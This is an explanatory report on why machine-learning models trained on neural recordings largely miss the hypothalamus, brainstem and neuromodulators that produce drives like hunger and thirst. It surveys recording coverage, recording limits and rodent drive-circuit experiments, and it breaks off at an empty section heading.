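# Missing drive systems in brain models trained on neural recordings: hypothalamus, brainstem and neuromodulators

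## Recording-trained brain models and the brain's drive systems

A recording-trained brain model is a machine-learning model that researchers fit to recorded brain activity until it predicts activity outside its training data. Such models exist for mice, monkeys and people. Some researchers hope that later versions, trained on far more data, could substitute for a full brain emulation.

Most large recordings come from the cortex and the hippocampus. The cortex is the brain's outer sheet and handles perception, planning and language. The hippocampus lies beneath it and is needed for forming new memories. Hunger, thirst, reward and mood depend heavily on the hypothalamus, the brainstem, a few chemicals that act across wide areas of the brain, and signals from the body. Hunger and thirst are drives, internal states that make an animal seek particular outcomes. A model fitted only to the cortex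 and hippocampus might have much of an animal's perception and knowledge but none of its drives. It might also have more of them than expected, because the recorded and unrecorded regions constantly affect each other.

### How researchers train one

The data come in several forms. Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles lined with electrodes, detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Software sorts the spikes into units, each of which is one neuron or a few whose spikes it cannot separate. Calcium imaging films neurons containing a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cell fires. It covers many more cells than electrodes do but measures their timing less precisely. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen from outside the skull, and each point in its image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Some datasets also record what the subject saw or heard and how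 it moved.

Training consists of hiding part of the data and scoring the model's prediction of it. In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) set two such tests on spikes from 139 mice. In one, the model reconstructs the activity of some neurons from others recorded at the same moment. In the other, it predicts the next 200 milliseconds from past activity. Models can also be trained to predict responses from the stimulus. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to do all three, using calcium signals from 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The network can also decode the animal's running speed and pupil size from neural activity. Accuracy kept rising with more data but levelled off with larger networks, so recordings are the limiting factor.

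The fMRI model TRIBE v2 predicts brain scans from video, sound and text. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. When it predicts, it receives no brain activity and no information about the viewer's bodily state, such as whether they had eaten recently.

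Models can predict the activity of hidden neurons because neurons in a population do not act independently. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that much of a population's activity consists of collective patterns, which researchers can recover from different subsets of its neurons and which recur across animals doing the same task. A method called NeuroPaint learns from other animals to infer activity in brain areas that were not recorded in a given animal. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) reports that it predicted single neurons in held-out areas better than simpler methods did. NeuroPaint still needs recordings of the missing area from other animals.

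For spike counts, the usual scoring rule treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur independently at some average rate:

$$P(y \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{y} e^{-\lambda}}{y!}$$

Here $y$ is the number of spikes that one neuron fired in one short time bin, and $\lambda$ is the average number that the model predicts for that neuron and bin. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $y!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $y$ (with $0! = 1$). $P(y \mid \lambda)$ is the probability of seeing exactly $y$ spikes if the prediction is right. Training raises this probability across all the data. In practice that means minimising its negative logarithm, added up over every neuron $i$ and time bin $t$:

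$$L = \sum_{i,t} \left( \lambda_{i,t} - y_{i,t} \ln \lambda_{i,t} \right)$$

The $y!$ term is left out of the loss because it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a neuron fires 3 spikes in a bin. If the model predicted 3, the probability of that count is 0.22 and the loss is 3 − 3 ln 3, about −0.30. A prediction of 2 gives a probability of 0.18 and a loss of −0.08. A prediction of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.013 and a loss of 2.58. The loss is only slightly higher for a near miss, but much higher when the model predicts that an active neuron will be nearly silent.

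*Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021) converts this likelihood into bits per spike, which measures how much better a model predicts spikes than each neuron's average rate does. The best model that Andre and colleagues tested scored 0.46 for hidden neurons, removing about 19% of the misfit left by always predicting the average. No model could remove all of it, because individual spikes vary randomly even when the true rate is known.

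The loss has no term for the animal's needs, so hunger can affect training only through $\lambda$. If hunger changes how the recorded neurons fire, a model that infers how hungry the animal is will predict their activity better, and training will push the model toward doing so. Hunger is then a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that affects the data. If every animal was equally hungry throughout the recordings, there is no variation to infer, and training absorbs the effect of hunger into each neuron's baseline.

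### The mouse visual cortex model

The best-known model of this kind comes from Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Their mice watched video clips, with their heads fixed in place above a treadmill, while a microscope filmed calcium signals in the visual cortex. The main training set holds more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from eight mice and around 66,000 neurons. Four networks, trained together, turn the video into predicted activity:

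- The perspective network uses the position of the pupil to work out where the eye is pointing, then traces rays of light from the screen to estimate the image on the retina.
- The modulation network takes the mouse's running speed, its pupil diameter and how fast the pupil is changing. It condenses them into eight numbers that stand for the animal's behavioural state and arousal.
- The core does most of the work. Its first layers extract visual features from the video, and its later layers carry information from frame to frame and mix in the eight numbers.
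- The readout assigns each neuron a position in the visual scene, 512 weights on the core's features, and a baseline. It multiplies, adds and exponentiates, so the predicted activity can never be negative.

The team trained all four with the Poisson loss, using activity estimated from the calcium signal in place of counted spikes.

They then froze the core and attached new copies of the other three networks for mice that were not in its training data. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of recording per new mouse was enough to pass a score of 0.65, where 1 is the best that noise in the recordings allows. Models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour. The transferred models also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other types of stimuli that were not used in training. The core had evidently learned something general about mouse vision, and this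 result encourages people to think about scaling the method up to whole brains.

Running and pupil size are this model's only information about the animal's internal state. Removing the modulation network cut accuracy by just 2.8%, but this is weak evidence that internal state hardly matters. The score compares responses averaged over repeated showings of the same clip, and averaging removes much of the variation between showings, including variation due to arousal. The mice also had no decisions to make, and Wang and colleagues describe the model as covering parts of the visual system under passive viewing.

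### The contrast with structural emulation

To build a structural emulation, researchers preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, and trace the neurons and their connections across the images. They then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and simulate the whole network on a computer. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into "scanning", which reads out one particular brain, and "functionalization", which is working out the rules by which its neurons compute. A recording-trained model needs no scan and learns an approximation of the rules from neural activity alone. People disagree about whether such a model copies the causes of behaviour or only the outputs.

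*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress on the structural route. Several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains exist. For mammals, checking the traced neurons by hand remains slow and expensive, and the image data for even a small brain can reach exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Most existing structural models also have trouble with drives because they leave out neuromodulation. But a complete scan would at least contain the neurons of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas a recording covers only the areas where someone aimed a probe or microscope.

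The high cost of brain emulation is one reason some people look for alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a workshop rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety and also the least feasible. The paper instead proposes "embodied digital twins", models that learn from neural activity, behaviour and body measurements and then control a simulated body. Part of their appeal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an emulated human should inherit human motivations and values. Bostrom was writing about detailed simulations of a whole brain, though, so applying his argument to a model trained on partial recordings needs further argument. The paper acknowledges that its safety case rests on assumptions that are difficult to evaluate, and that inherited human motives could include aggression and power-seeking.

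*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a forum post, recommends training AI on brain-implant data from kind volunteers, and expects the results to be aligned with human interests because they would be "basically copies". Mitelut (2024) goes further in *A theory of neural emulators*, arguing that a model trained only on neural dynamics and behaviour could become indistinguishable from its source, conscious states included, without anyone understanding the mechanism. He cites the finding that electrical stimulation during brain surgery can produce emotions, images and even an urge to act, and infers that these states don't require their natural chain of causes. But the surgeon is stimulating a living brain that still has its hypothalamus and brainstem, so the finding shows that an outside trigger can start such a state but leaves open whether a system without those circuits could have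 it.

Some neuroscientists prefer to combine the two approaches. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026) argues for training networks whose areas and connections follow real wiring diagrams. His proposal centres the model on the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, and again leaves the drives to other parts of the brain.

### Hypothalamus, brainstem and neuromodulators

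The hypothalamus is an almond-sized region at the base of the human brain. Neurons in and around it monitor the blood's temperature, salt concentration and levels of hormones from fat and the gut. They respond by changing hormone release and by making the animal hungry, thirsty or sleepy. Much of this work is homeostasis, which means keeping a bodily variable near a target value called its set point. Other hypothalamic cells influence sex, aggression and parental care.

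The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It regulates breathing and heartbeat, contains the circuits for chewing, licking and swallowing, and receives signals from the gut, heart and lungs, largely through the vagus nerve. Much of interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal condition, starts here. In this report, "drive system" means the circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that sense needs and produce drives.

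Much of the signalling between neurons is fast and local. One cell releases a chemical onto another, and the effect fades within milliseconds. Neuromodulators instead spread over wide areas from small groups of cells and change how the neurons there respond to other inputs, sometimes for minutes.

Dopamine comes mainly from the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and acts most strongly on the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which makes dopamine a teaching signal. Its level also affects how hard an animal will work for a reward. Noradrenaline comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of brainstem cells, and rises with alertness. Serotonin, from the raphe nuclei along the middle of the brainstem, affects mood, sleep, appetite and patience, and researchers have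 not agreed on a single function that explains these effects. Acetylcholine, from the basal forebrain and brainstem, supports wakefulness and attention. The hypothalamus releases small proteins of its own, such as orexin, which keeps animals awake and promotes food-seeking.

A region's neuromodulatory state is the mix of these chemicals acting on it at a given moment. An electrode in the cortex measures spikes that this state has already altered, but not the state itself.

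### Two separate questions

Neural recordings may contain information about what an animal wants. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, note that neural dynamics within one individual shift with arousal, neuromodulatory state and satiation, which makes this plausible. It could be tested by training a model on cortical recordings from animals that are sometimes hungry and sometimes full, then checking whether the model's internal variables can be used to tell the two states apart.

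The other question is whether the model itself would want anything. Here "want" is meant functionally. A system wants something if it works to reduce a need when the need grows and stops when the need is met. That requires a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs, as eating changes the blood sugar that the brain then senses. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish models that predict neural recordings from models of the brain as a controller that pursues objectives through a body.

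A model can infer the state of a drive without having a working drive system, and the reverse is also possible. A model trained on years of temperature readings from a house could infer where the owners set the thermostat, but it would never switch on the heating. A simple thermostat does switch on the heating, without any knowledge of the house. A doctor who wanted to detect craving in a patient's brain activity would only need a model that infers the patient's state, while a digital stand-in for the patient would also need a working drive system.

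## Which brain regions the large recording datasets cover

Most large datasets omit the hypothalamus and brainstem. The main exception is a 2025 map of the mouse brain, which covers the brainstem well but only parts of the hypothalamus.

### The International Brain Laboratory map

The laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory consortium train mice on one task with the same equipment so that they can pool their recordings. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes 621,733 units that 12 laboratories recorded with 699 Neuropixels probes in 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to move a striped patch to the middle of a screen and got a drop of water when it succeeded. The probes passed through 279 areas, which the consortium says make up 95% of the mouse brain by volume. An earlier Neuropixels survey had recorded almost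 30,000 neurons in 42 regions, according to the preLights summary *Distributed correlates of visually guided behavior across the mouse brain*.

Only 75,708 of the units, about 12%, passed the team's tests for a well-isolated neuron, which require a large enough electrical signal, few missed spikes, and no spikes closer together than a single cell could fire. The main analyses kept only regions with at least 20 such neurons, spread over at least two sessions with five or more each, which left 201 regions and 62,857 neurons.

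The 201 regions include 42 of the 43 areas into which the standard mouse atlas divides the main part of the cortex, and almost 60 regions of the midbrain and hindbrain. Among the latter are the nucleus of the solitary tract, where signals from the vagus nerve enter the brain, and the parabrachial nucleus, which relays many of them onward. Some of these midbrain and hindbrain regions have nearly as many recorded neurons as the primary visual cortex, which has 819. The intermediate reticular nucleus, in the lowest part of the brainstem, has 720.

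Coverage of the hypothalamus is much worse. The atlas divides it into about 40 regions, and only six are on the list: the medial and lateral preoptic areas, the parastrial nucleus, the perifornical nucleus, the zona incerta and the lateral hypothalamic area, which matters for feeding and wakefulness. The list lacks the arcuate nucleus, which contains the best-known hunger neurons, and the subfornical organ and median preoptic nucleus, two of the main sites that generate thirst. It also lacks two sources of neuromodulators: the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to much of the forebrain, and the locus coeruleus.

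Volume doesn't explain the gap in coverage of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus takes up about 3% of the mouse brain, and the midbrain and hindbrain together take up about 18%. A grid of probes that sampled all tissue equally would record roughly 18,000 of the 621,733 units in the hypothalamus and 110,000 in the brainstem. The actual number for the hypothalamus is probably lower, because it lies at the bottom of the brain and only the deepest insertions reach it.

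Each region's share of the brain's neurons is less certain than its share of volume. *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (2018) reported that neuron counts existed for only about 4% of regions, and that estimates often differed by as much as threefold. But the cerebellum holds more than half of a mouse's neurons, so the hypothalamus's share of neurons is probably smaller than its share of volume. A grid could sample the hypothalamus in proportion to its neurons and still miss the nuclei that matter most for drives.

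### Why a grid misses small nuclei

The laboratories placed their probes on a regular grid, and the number of probes that cross a region depends on how large the region looks from above:

$$\text{expected crossings} = \frac{A}{d^{2}}$$

Here $A$ is the region's area seen along the direction of the probes, and $d$ is the distance between neighbouring probes. If $d$ is 0.5 mm, a cortical area 2 mm square ($A$ = 4 mm²) contains 16 grid points. At least two laboratories repeated each insertion, so there are at least 32 crossings. Each probe recorded 108 well-isolated neurons on average, and a Neuropixels probe usually records along about 3.8 mm of its length, so the yield is about 28 neurons per millimetre. If the cortex there is 1 mm thick, 32 crossings produce about 900 neurons, close to the real figure for the primary visual cortex.

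The chance that any grid point lands in a nucleus 0.25 mm across is only one in four. When one does, two crossings of 0.25 mm produce about 14 neurons, still too few to pass the 20-neuron test. Real grids are less regular because probes drift off target and yields vary by region, but Angelaki and colleagues confirm the general pattern that larger regions received more recordings and usually contributed more neurons.

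The dataset's record in the DANDI Archive, a public store of neural recordings, describes the grid as unbiased. This is true in the sense that each cubic millimetre of tissue has a similar chance of meeting a probe. But sampling evenly by volume is the wrong approach for a model of drives, because a small region can affect much of the brain. A mouse's locus coeruleus has roughly 1,500 neurons on each side of the brain but sends noradrenaline to nearly the whole cortex.

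Some probes did reach the hypothalamus, and its lateral preoptic area was among the regions from which the team could best decode the mouse's coming choice. However, that analysis did not separate choice from things that vary with it, such as the position of the patch. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees praised the map for revealing strong choice signals in the midbrain and hindbrain, which a "cortico-centric" literature had overlooked. So data from deep regions are scarce partly because neuroscientists have chosen to look elsewhere.

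Many analyses also need several areas recorded at the same time, which excludes much more of the data. *SPIDER* (2026) estimates which areas influence which others by combining sessions that recorded different sets of areas. It required at least five well-isolated, reasonably active neurons per area and enough overlap between sessions to link them. Of the 279 areas, 50 met these criteria, with 4,074 neurons in total, and the paper describes them as cortical, hippocampal, thalamic and midbrain. The estimates matched known wiring well for pairs of areas recorded in the same session, but were close to chance for pairs that never were.

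Learning how hunger neurons affect the cortex requires recording the hypothalamus and the relevant cortical area in the same session. But most mice had only two probes in the brain at a time, and each probe mainly samples areas that lie above and below each other. A laboratory that wants to record a particular pair of areas has to target that pair deliberately.

### Units with no known transmitter

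The list of 201 regions does include several sources of neuromodulators, among them the substantia nigra pars compacta, which supplies dopamine, and the dorsal raphe nucleus, which supplies serotonin. But Angelaki and colleagues make no claims about which neurons release which chemical, and both regions contain several types of neuron. The dorsal raphe, for instance, mixes serotonin neurons with others that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, or glutamate, its main excitatory one.

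A raphe unit might fire less after each reward. If it releases serotonin, serotonin levels may fall across large parts of the forebrain, and many thousands of neurons may respond differently. If it releases GABA onto its neighbours, they may become more active, and serotonin may rise instead. The spikes look the same in both cases. A model fitted to them can learn that the unit's activity goes along with certain changes in the cortex, but not what would happen if serotonin itself rose or fell, so it can't predict the effect of a drug that acts on serotonin. Researchers also can't have the model treat all the dopamine neurons in 139 mice as one type, which would let it combine evidence from animals that each contributed a handful.

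The labels would also help with interpreting reward signals. Responses to reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain, but Angelaki and colleagues caution that these may partly or mainly reflect the licking that follows a reward. Confirmed dopamine neurons would provide a reference point, because their typical response to unexpected reward is well known from other work.

The shape of a neuron's spikes sometimes reveals its cell type, though the team did not try to use it. Andre and colleagues cite evidence that a neuron's pattern of activity also partly reveals its type. Optical tagging is a more reliable way to label cells. Researchers breed mice in which only one cell type responds to light, flash a light near the probe, and note which units fire immediately. This needs a different genetic line for each cell type, whereas the consortium used one standard strain to keep its laboratories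 comparable.

### Mouse visual cortex and whole zebrafish brains

The biggest mouse datasets by number of neurons come from a much smaller part of the brain. All 2.3 million neurons used for OmniMouse are in the visual cortex, as are those used for the model of Wang and colleagues. Willeke and colleagues used only excitatory neurons, which increase the activity of the cells they contact. Their behavioural measures cover running and the pupil, but not body weight or time since the last meal.

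OmniMouse has almost four times as many neurons as the International Brain Laboratory map has units. If the two were pooled, fewer than 1% of the cells would come from the hypothalamus, even on the generous assumption that the map's grid sampled it in full proportion. This imbalance matters during training because the usual loss adds up the errors of every neuron, so a model could predict the hypothalamus badly with almost no effect on its score. Researchers can give neurons from deep regions more weight, but that doesn't add information about nuclei that nobody sampled.

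The larval zebrafish is the clearest example of a vertebrate with near-complete coverage. At about a week old it has around 100,000 neurons and is almost transparent, so a microscope can sweep a thin sheet of light through the head and film most of the brain, including the hypothalamus, the raphe and the locus coeruleus. Each sweep typically takes about a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. Willeke and colleagues describe a forecasting model called POCO that was trained on fewer than 90,000 neurons, about 77,000 of them from zebrafish.

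Datasets from larval zebrafish show that mammalian datasets leave out the drive system because of practical limits on recording, and that a model can train on both the sensory and the deep regions of one animal. They are less useful for understanding human motivation. Fish and mammals share many hypothalamic cell types, but zebrafish have no layered cortex like ours, and a week-old larva has only just begun to feed itself.

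### Human scans and the atlases that divide them

Functional MRI covers all or nearly all of the head, so human scans usually include the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many models never receive that part of the image, often because researchers reduce the scan's tens or hundreds of thousands of points, called voxels, to a few hundred averages, one for each region in an atlas. If the atlas has no region for the hypothalamus, the training data leave out its voxels.

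The term "whole-brain" hides this. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, note that it usually refers to the cortex and need not include subcortical or brainstem structures. Their review concerns simulations built from maps of the connections between regions, but models trained on scans follow much the same convention:

| Division of the brain | Example of its use | Hypothalamus | Brainstem |
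|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer atlas, cortex only | The first TRIBE model | Absent | Absent |
| Schaefer atlas plus Tian atlas of deeper regions | Brain-JEPA | Absent | Absent |
| Automated anatomical labelling (AAL), original version | Studies of scans and of electrodes in patients | Absent | Absent |
| Human Connectome Project standard format | Many fMRI datasets | Merged into a larger block | One block |

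The first version of TRIBE, which won a prediction contest in 2025, predicted activity for 1,000 patches of cortex. TRIBE v2 works at a finer scale, but the released model predicts activity only at about 20,000 points on the cortical surface, so it doesn't cover the hypothalamus.

Brain-JEPA (2024) has broader coverage, but it includes no regions in the hypothalamus or the brainstem. It is trained on scans from tens of thousands of participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and learns by predicting an abstract summary of hidden parts of each scan. It divides the brain into 450 regions, 400 in the cortex and 50 deeper. The deeper regions include the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus and striatum. Brain-JEPA therefore receives signals from regions that respond to rewards, but none directly from the cells that sense needs or release dopamine.

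This omission would be fairly easy to fix, since the raw scans already exist. A newer version of the AAL atlas, AAL3, adds several small brainstem nuclei, including the ventral tegmental area, the raphe nuclei and the locus coeruleus. The Human Connectome Project, a large American scanning study, includes the whole brainstem in its standard files, along with a region labeled the ventral diencephalon that contains the hypothalamus. But that region also contains several unrelated structures, so its average signal is a poor measure of hunger. The quality of the signal that a finer atlas would extract is a harder problem.

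### Electrodes in patients

Electrodes inside the human skull measure electrical activity directly, with much better timing than fMRI. Surgeons implant them for medical reasons, most often to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and the patient may agree to take part in research while the electrodes are in place. The recording sites therefore depend on where doctors suspect the seizures start, usually the cortex, hippocampus or amygdala.

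The second half of *SPIDER* uses a public dataset of this type with 51 patients. Some had flat grids on the surface of the brain and others had thin electrodes running into it. The electrodes were mostly on the left side, so the analysis kept only the left hemisphere. It assigned each electrode to an AAL region and pooled 43 patients, which gave 38 regions, all cortical. The hippocampus was excluded because the analysis classed it as subcortical. Combining patients covered much more of the cortex, but it could not add regions where no patient had an electrode. About 71% of the pairs of regions had been recorded together in at least one person.

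A few patients provide deeper recordings. During operations to implant stimulators for Parkinson's disease, surgeons sometimes record from the substantia nigra, and some teams have done this while the patient played a simple game for money. The sessions last minutes, involve a handful of neurons and come from people whose dopamine neurons are dying. Researchers can use the recordings to test a hypothesis about reward, but they are far too small to train a general model.

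### Why deep regions are hard to record

Brain tissue scatters light, so a standard two-photon microscope, the kind used for the visual cortex datasets, can image no deeper than about a millimetre. That is roughly the thickness of a mouse's cortex, and its hypothalamus is about 5 mm down. Researchers can implant a thin lens to see deeper, but the lens destroys the tissue in its path and shows only a small patch at its tip.

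Standard Neuropixels probes are 10 mm long, enough to reach the hypothalamus, but each one reads only 384 of its 960 recording sites at a time, usually as one continuous stretch. When the tip is in the hypothalamus, that stretch normally ends below the cortex. The hypothalamus also straddles the midline, directly beneath a large vein, so experimenters have to insert the probe at an angle. Angelaki and colleagues found spikes harder to sort into units in some regions than in others, and suggest that densely packed cell bodies may be one reason.

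The nuclei are small and contain mixed cell types. In the arcuate nucleus, neurons that promote eating sit among neurons that suppress it, and an electrode picks up both without distinguishing them. fMRI is worse because one voxel averages the two groups, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other.

Movement is especially a problem in the brainstem, which shifts slightly with every heartbeat and breath. A shift of a few hundredths of a millimetre can move a neuron away from the site recording it. In human scans, the pulsing of a large artery and a fluid-filled cavity next to the brainstem changes the signal in ways that look like neural activity. Breathing also disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. The hypothalamus sits above an air-filled sinus, which distorts the image and weakens the signal. Both regions are also far from the detectors around the head.

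Limited scan resolution adds to these problems. The human locus coeruleus is about 15 mm long but only around 2 mm wide, and a voxel in a good standard scan is 2 mm on each side, so most voxels that touch it also contain surrounding tissue. Many studies then blur the image to reduce noise, which mixes the nucleus with its surroundings further.

The strongest barrier to recording these regions in people is the risk of surgery. Any electrode can cause bleeding, and even a small bleed in the brainstem can stop a person breathing or leave them unable to move. Doctors accept that risk only when the electrode might treat an illness, so human data from these regions will not grow the way cortical data can.

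### Newer attempts to reach deep regions

Functional ultrasound avoids light scattering by using sound, which travels well through soft tissue. It measures changes in blood volume, and in mice it can image a slice through the full depth of the brain at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. The human skull blocks much of the signal. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for a trial of an ultrasound implant from the non-profit Forest Neurotech that sits beneath the skull but outside the brain. The first participants are patients who have already had part of the skull removed after an injury. Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with backing from OpenAI, also plans to use ultrasound to communicate with neurons deep in the brain.

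Stronger scanners help too. Standard research scanners have a field strength of 3 tesla, and the newest widely used ones reach 7. In 2025, a group from Northeastern University and Massachusetts General Hospital scanned around 90 people with 7-tesla fMRI, using voxels about 1.1 mm wide, to map the network that monitors and regulates the body. The map included small brainstem nuclei and the hypothalamus. The scans showed more than 90% of the connections that the group expected from tracing studies in animals.

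That is good evidence that fMRI signals from deep brain regions carry real information when researchers take enough care. But the map shows connections averaged over a group of people lying still, and a model of drives would need to follow one person's hypothalamus as their needs change. Ultrasound and fMRI also both measure blood, so neither can separate the intermingled cell types of the arcuate nucleus.

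A Neuropixels probe for primates, described in 2025, has a 45 mm shank that reaches most of the depth of a macaque's brain. It could provide single-neuron recordings from the deep regions of an animal much closer to humans than a mouse is.

Existing technology is enough to cover the mouse hypothalamus better. Many laboratories already record there with lenses, light-collecting fibres or probes, but each usually studies one nucleus or cell type, with its own task and in a few animals. Nobody has combined these experiments into a standard dataset on the scale of the cortical ones. A rough calculation suggests that such a dataset is feasible. A probe that crosses 1.5 mm of hypothalamus at the average yield of the International Brain Laboratory map would record about 42 well-isolated neurons, so 5,000 neurons would take about 120 insertions, compared with the 699 made for that map. Deep yields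 may well be lower than average, but even at half the rate the project would need only about a third as many insertions as the map did.

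## How the hypothalamus and brainstem produce wants

Thirst is a good drive to follow from need to action because the need shows up in the blood and researchers have found the neurons that respond to it. An animal that loses water has less blood, and the blood is saltier. The neurons that detect this lie in the lamina terminalis, a thin strip at the front of the hypothalamus. Most of the brain sits behind a barrier that keeps out many substances in the blood. Two parts of the lamina terminalis, one of them the subfornical organ, lack this barrier, so their neurons can respond directly to salt and to hormones released during water loss. Both connect to the median preoptic nucleus, which combines their signals and sends the result to other parts of the hypothalamus and to the thalamus. *Neural Architecture Underlying Thirst Regulation* (Augustine, 2019) showed that excitatory neurons in this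 nucleus are essential for combining these signals and passing them on.

### Neurons that make mice thirsty

In 2017 a Stanford team that included William Allen, Laura DeNardo and Liqun Luo identified which median preoptic neurons matter for thirst. They used genetically altered mice in which an injected drug permanently tags any neuron active at the time. The team deprived the mice of water for 48 hours, injected the drug, and later compared the tags with a second marker of activity. The tag marked 65% of the neurons that dehydration activated, and dehydration activated 96% of the tagged neurons. Warmth activated a different set of neurons, mixed in among the thirst neurons. Gene readings from single cells showed that the thirst neurons in the median preoptic nucleus belong to one excitatory type.

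The tag also let the team add a protein that makes neurons fire in response to light, a technique known as optogenetics. When they shone light through a fibre into the brains of mice that had already drunk all they wanted, the mice began to drink, and they stopped when the light went off. They drank faster as the rate of light pulses rose from 2.5 to 20 per second. Mice that had earlier learned to press a lever for water started pressing again, and they also pressed faster at higher pulse rates. In control mice, the tags marked neurons that were active on an ordinary day with water available, and light never made these mice drink. Silencing the thirst neurons in dehydrated mice made them drink less. The groups were small, usually five mice, but the difference from the controls was large.

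Mice also avoided the side of a box where the light came on. The team then left the light pulsing constantly and gave the mice a lever that paused it for 20 seconds. Over several sessions the mice learned to press it, and they kept pressing for the full half hour without slowing down. Faster pulses made them press more. No water was available, so the only reward for pressing was relief from the stimulation.

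This fits drive-reduction theory, an old idea in psychology that a need creates an unpleasant state and animals learn whatever reduces it. In Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, Allen's summary is that animals drink to "feel less bad". Another group's experiments, in *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, led to the same conclusion.

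The team also recorded the thirst neurons while mice drank. When a thirsty mouse licked a full water bottle, the neurons' activity fell within about a minute. Licking an empty bottle did not lower it. When the mouse had to press a lever for each drop, the activity took many minutes to fall, and longer still when each drop required six presses. The activity therefore tracks how much water the animal has taken in.

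It does so well before the water reaches the blood, since the body takes 15 to 30 minutes to begin absorbing it. Augustine found two early signals that do this. Inhibitory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus respond to drinking, but not to eating solid food, and directly suppress the thirst neurons of the subfornical organ. Mice in which these inhibitory neurons don't work drink too much. Other inhibitory neurons, within the subfornical organ, respond when the contents of the gut become more dilute.

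Luo points out that most laboratories that train mice restrict their water and then reward them with it. Thirst therefore motivates the animals in many recording studies to do the task. These include the mice recorded for the International Brain Laboratory map, so a model trained on the data in its main analyses would learn from thirsty animals without any data from the cells that produce thirst.

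### Hunger neurons and dopamine

Hunger depends heavily on neurons in the arcuate nucleus that make agouti-related protein (AgRP). *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) showed that activating only 800 of these neurons with light made untrained mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice chose food over water, and they ate more when more neurons responded to the light or when the stimulation was faster or longer. Activating a neighbouring group, the POMC neurons, reduced eating and body weight.

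Later recordings showed that AgRP neurons fall nearly silent within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, so it was unclear how they could drive the meal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) imitated this sequence by stimulating the neurons with light in well-fed mice for up to an hour with no food present, then switching the light off and offering food. After an hour of stimulation, the mice ate almost as much as they would after a night without food. One minute was enough to raise intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes. Delaying the food until half an hour after the light went off reduced the effect only modestly.

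Mice also worked for food after the stimulation ended. When each pellet required more presses than the last, they pressed the food lever an average of 223 times and a lever that did nothing 28 times.

Unlike AgRP neurons, thirst neurons in the subfornical organ affected drinking only while they were being stimulated. Mice licked a water spout about 508 times while Chen and colleagues stimulated these neurons, against 3 times without stimulation, but an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect. So hunger leaves some lasting change in the circuits that receive the AgRP signal, but thirst signals, at least those from the subfornical organ, don't. During a meal, a recording would show almost no activity in the AgRP neurons even while the animal was still very keen to eat.

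Studies also disagreed about whether activity in AgRP neurons is pleasant or unpleasant. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided places where the neurons were active and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Chen and colleagues found that AgRP activity could be rewarding.

*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hunger can be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding. The team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for motivation, while activating AgRP neurons with a drug. With no food around, average dopamine levels did not rise. When food arrived, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. The response to cocaine shrank.

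AgRP neurons have no direct connection to the midbrain's dopamine neurons, so Bacharach and colleagues looked for an indirect route. The strongest effect ran through the paraventricular nucleus, also in the hypothalamus. There, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, a small protein that suppresses neurons with a particular receptor for it. Activating AgRP neurons also roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second, which makes the dopamine neurons easier to excite when food appears.

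The dopamine mattered most early in the meal. Silencing the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced eating over the next half hour, but silencing them from minute 10 to minute 15 had no effect. When the team silenced them only as mice approached the food, the mice approached just as often but ate less.

### The need for company

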